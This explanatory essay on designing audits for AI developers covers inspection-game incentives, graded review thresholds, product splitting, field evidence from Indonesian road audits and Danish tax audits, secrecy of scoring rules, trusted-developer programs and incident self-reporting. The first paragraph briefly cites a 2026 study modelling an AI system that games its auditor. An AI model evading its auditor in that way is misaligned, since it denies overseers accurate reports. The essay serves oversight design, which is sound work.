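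A regulator that decides each year whether checks are worth the effort may undo its own deterrent. Suppose a check takes two staff-days, catching a misstatement is worth 50 staff-days, and checks detect 80% of misstatements. Checks are then worth the effort only if at least 5% of declarations are false. Below 5%, the regulator stops checking, more developers lie, and the share climbs back. Doubling the penalty halves the rate of checks needed for deterrence, from 12.5% to 6.25%, but the share of false declarations still settles at 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern, which it calls the "paradox of penalties", in a game between an AI system and its auditor. The regulator can avoid this by committing to a rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even in years when the checks find nothing.

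Checks can also lead reviewers to accuse honest developers. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of honest declarations, 120 checks a year would produce about six false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, once checks are frequent enough to deter gaming, further checks only add to the harm to honest developers. A firm that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while society does better with milder penalties and more checks. Their argument concerns checks for lying. A full safety review can still be worthwhile when every declaration is true, because it may find a fault the developer did not know about.

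### Thresholds and divided products

Penalties for lying don't deter a developer from truthfully keeping its system's score just under the threshold for review. The regulator can weaken this incentive by making the chance of review rise gradually with the score. Suppose the chance rises steadily from zero at a score of 20% to certainty at 40%. Lowering a score from 31% to 29% then cuts the chance of review by ten percentage points, whereas under a fixed threshold of 30% it could avoid a review that was otherwise certain. But the regulator would also skip a quarter of the systems that score 35%.

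A developer can make a review seem less valuable, without making a false statement, by dividing its product into several systems. If it registers one product as ten systems with a tenth of the users each, each system appears to have a tenth of the severity, although all ten may have the same fault. The regulator should add up the users of systems that share a developer, a model and a set of tools, and rank them as one case. The Illinois audit requirement similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

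### What happened when audits became certain

The best-known field test of this logic is Olken's (2007) *Monitoring Corruption*, which studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. Before construction began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Engineers working separately from the auditors later dug samples from the roads and surveyed local prices and wages to compare each road's actual cost with what the village claimed.

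In the villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. That difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058), but the evidence was stronger when Olken included smaller works such as culverts, which gave a difference of 9.1 percentage points (p = 0.034). The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered, because the effect was similar whether or not they had already visited during construction.

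Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited, which suggests that the detection rate and the penalty were low. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly had to fear the public meeting where auditors read out their findings. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

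Officials also seem to have shifted to forms of gain that auditors didn't examine. Audited projects gave more jobs to officials' relatives. In the villages without a promised audit, the missing money came almost entirely from overstated quantities of materials and labour, which are harder to verify than prices. If an AI regulator always checked the same few fields, misstatements might likewise move to the others, so it should pick the fields at random each time.

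*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish experiment in which tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 filers and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Past audits and letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither affected income that employers, banks and others reported directly to the tax authority, where evasion was already close to zero.

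This suggests that the regulator should get data from third parties wherever it can. A cloud provider may be able to confirm how much computing power a developer used, and a payment company may know whether a system can move money. Using such sources could do more to keep developers honest than checking them more often, though many facts about an AI system, such as how well its safeguards work, have no independent source.

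We cannot tell from either experiment how strongly AI developers would respond. The Indonesian engineers could measure a finished road, but an AI system may change between the declaration and the check. Large developers can also afford to dispute whether a vague answer was false, which lowers the effective detection rate. But a well-known developer may lose customers if a regulator publicly catches it lying, so its real penalty could be far larger than the fine.

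More official reviews may also weaken scrutiny by others. Olken found that inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect on average. In a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) build on the same experiment and report that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. If users and outside researchers reacted the same way, the net gain from extra reviews would be smaller than the inspection-game calculation implies.

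### Should the scoring rules be public?

Tax authorities argue that publishing their rules for selecting audits would help people avoid them. The IRS explained its selection methods to members of Elzayn and colleagues' team, which studied racial gaps in audits, but the team could not publish details that would let taxpayers manipulate their risk of selection. The same concern applies to a developer that knows exactly how many points each answer is worth.

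Secrecy has drawbacks too. A developer cannot challenge a mistake it cannot see, and outsiders cannot easily find bias in the score. Elzayn and colleagues had unusual access, but they say confidentiality still limited how far they could explore the model the IRS uses. Secrecy also discourages honest improvement, because a developer that doesn't know which features raise its score has less reason to change them.

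The case for keeping a score's weights private depends largely on how many declarations the regulator can verify, and is stronger when it can verify very few. Estornell and colleagues prove that, without checks, any published score that uses what people report about themselves gives some of them a reason to lie. With enough random checks, the regulator can publish the score, use the declared data and still make honesty the best choice.

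Hiding the *rate* of checks is harder to defend. As Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out, developers respond to the rate they expect, so a secret rate deters less than an announced one if they underestimate it. Secrecy could help if developers overestimated the rate or particularly disliked uncertainty, but their model includes neither. A new regulator might benefit from overestimates for a year or two, until developers compared experiences.

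The regulator has several options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It could publish its criteria and keep the weights private. The US government has disclosed, for example, that tax audit selection uses child custody records and ignores where a taxpayer lives. An AI regulator could go further and tell each developer which answers raised its score, so the developer could correct errors. It could also withhold tactical rules based on current threats until those rules expire.

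Outside auditors can also examine a secret score and publish their conclusions. GAO omitted sensitive details, including examples of how officers use particular information, from its 2012 customs report, but still published its criticism of how customs had tested the score. This works only if the auditor sees everything and the regulator cannot block an embarrassing finding.

Random checks of declarations complement both options, because even a developer that works out the weights risks being caught if it gives a false answer. For the regulator in the example, the best combination is probably public criteria, private weights, an outside audit every few years and an announced minimum rate of checks.

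### Lighter review for trusted developers

Manufacturers, shippers and carriers that join the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism improve their security practices, and in return customs is less likely to subject them to security examinations. An AI regulator could similarly promise fewer reviews to developers that keep good logs, give outside evaluators access and repair faults quickly. This would save reviews for riskier systems and reward improvements that the regulator could verify.

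Reviewing trusted developers less often also weakens deterrence. Suppose the regulator checks 5% of their declarations instead of 12.5%. If a developer still gains $100,000 by lying and a review still detects 80% of lies, the developer must stand to lose $2.5 million for honesty to pay. A $1 million fine is enough only if losing trusted status would cost the developer another $1.5 million. Trusted status therefore has to be valuable, and the regulator has to withdraw it from developers caught lying.

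The regulator should grant trusted status for practices it has inspected, not for a low count of recorded faults. Trusted developers get fewer reviews, which lead to fewer recorded faults, so a status based on that count could sustain itself. Trusted developers should stay in the random sample at the full rate so that the regulator can compare them with everyone else. Their status should not cover a new kind of system until someone has reviewed it.

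### Developers that report their own incidents

Developers that are most open about their failures can get worse risk scores as a result. In the earlier scoring example, one matching incident raised the probability of a fault from 4% to 14%, while a developer that didn't disclose a similar incident would have stayed at 4% or just below.

Suppose reporting an incident makes a review ten percentage points more likely, and a review costs the developer $100,000. Reporting then costs the developer $10,000 on average. If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment must exceed $50,000 to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is only 1%, the penalty must exceed $1 million. Reports of incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover are therefore the hardest to obtain through penalties alone.

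The regulator could avoid penalizing developers for reporting their own incidents by leaving those incidents out of their scores, but the scores would then omit real evidence of danger. As a compromise, it could waive fines for incidents that a developer reports promptly and fixes, and begin with a short check of the fault instead of a full review. It could also raise the scores of other systems with the same purpose, so that the developer that reported isn't the only one to attract attention. This protection should not cover deliberate harm or repeated failures to fix the same problem. Reports should never lower a score, or developers might file trivial ones.

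The regulator should also look for incidents that developers failed to report. During full reviews and random checks, staff can compare a system's logs with the reports its developer filed. If they find ten reportable incidents and the developer reported only two, that gap is better evidence of how open the developer is than the number of reports it filed.
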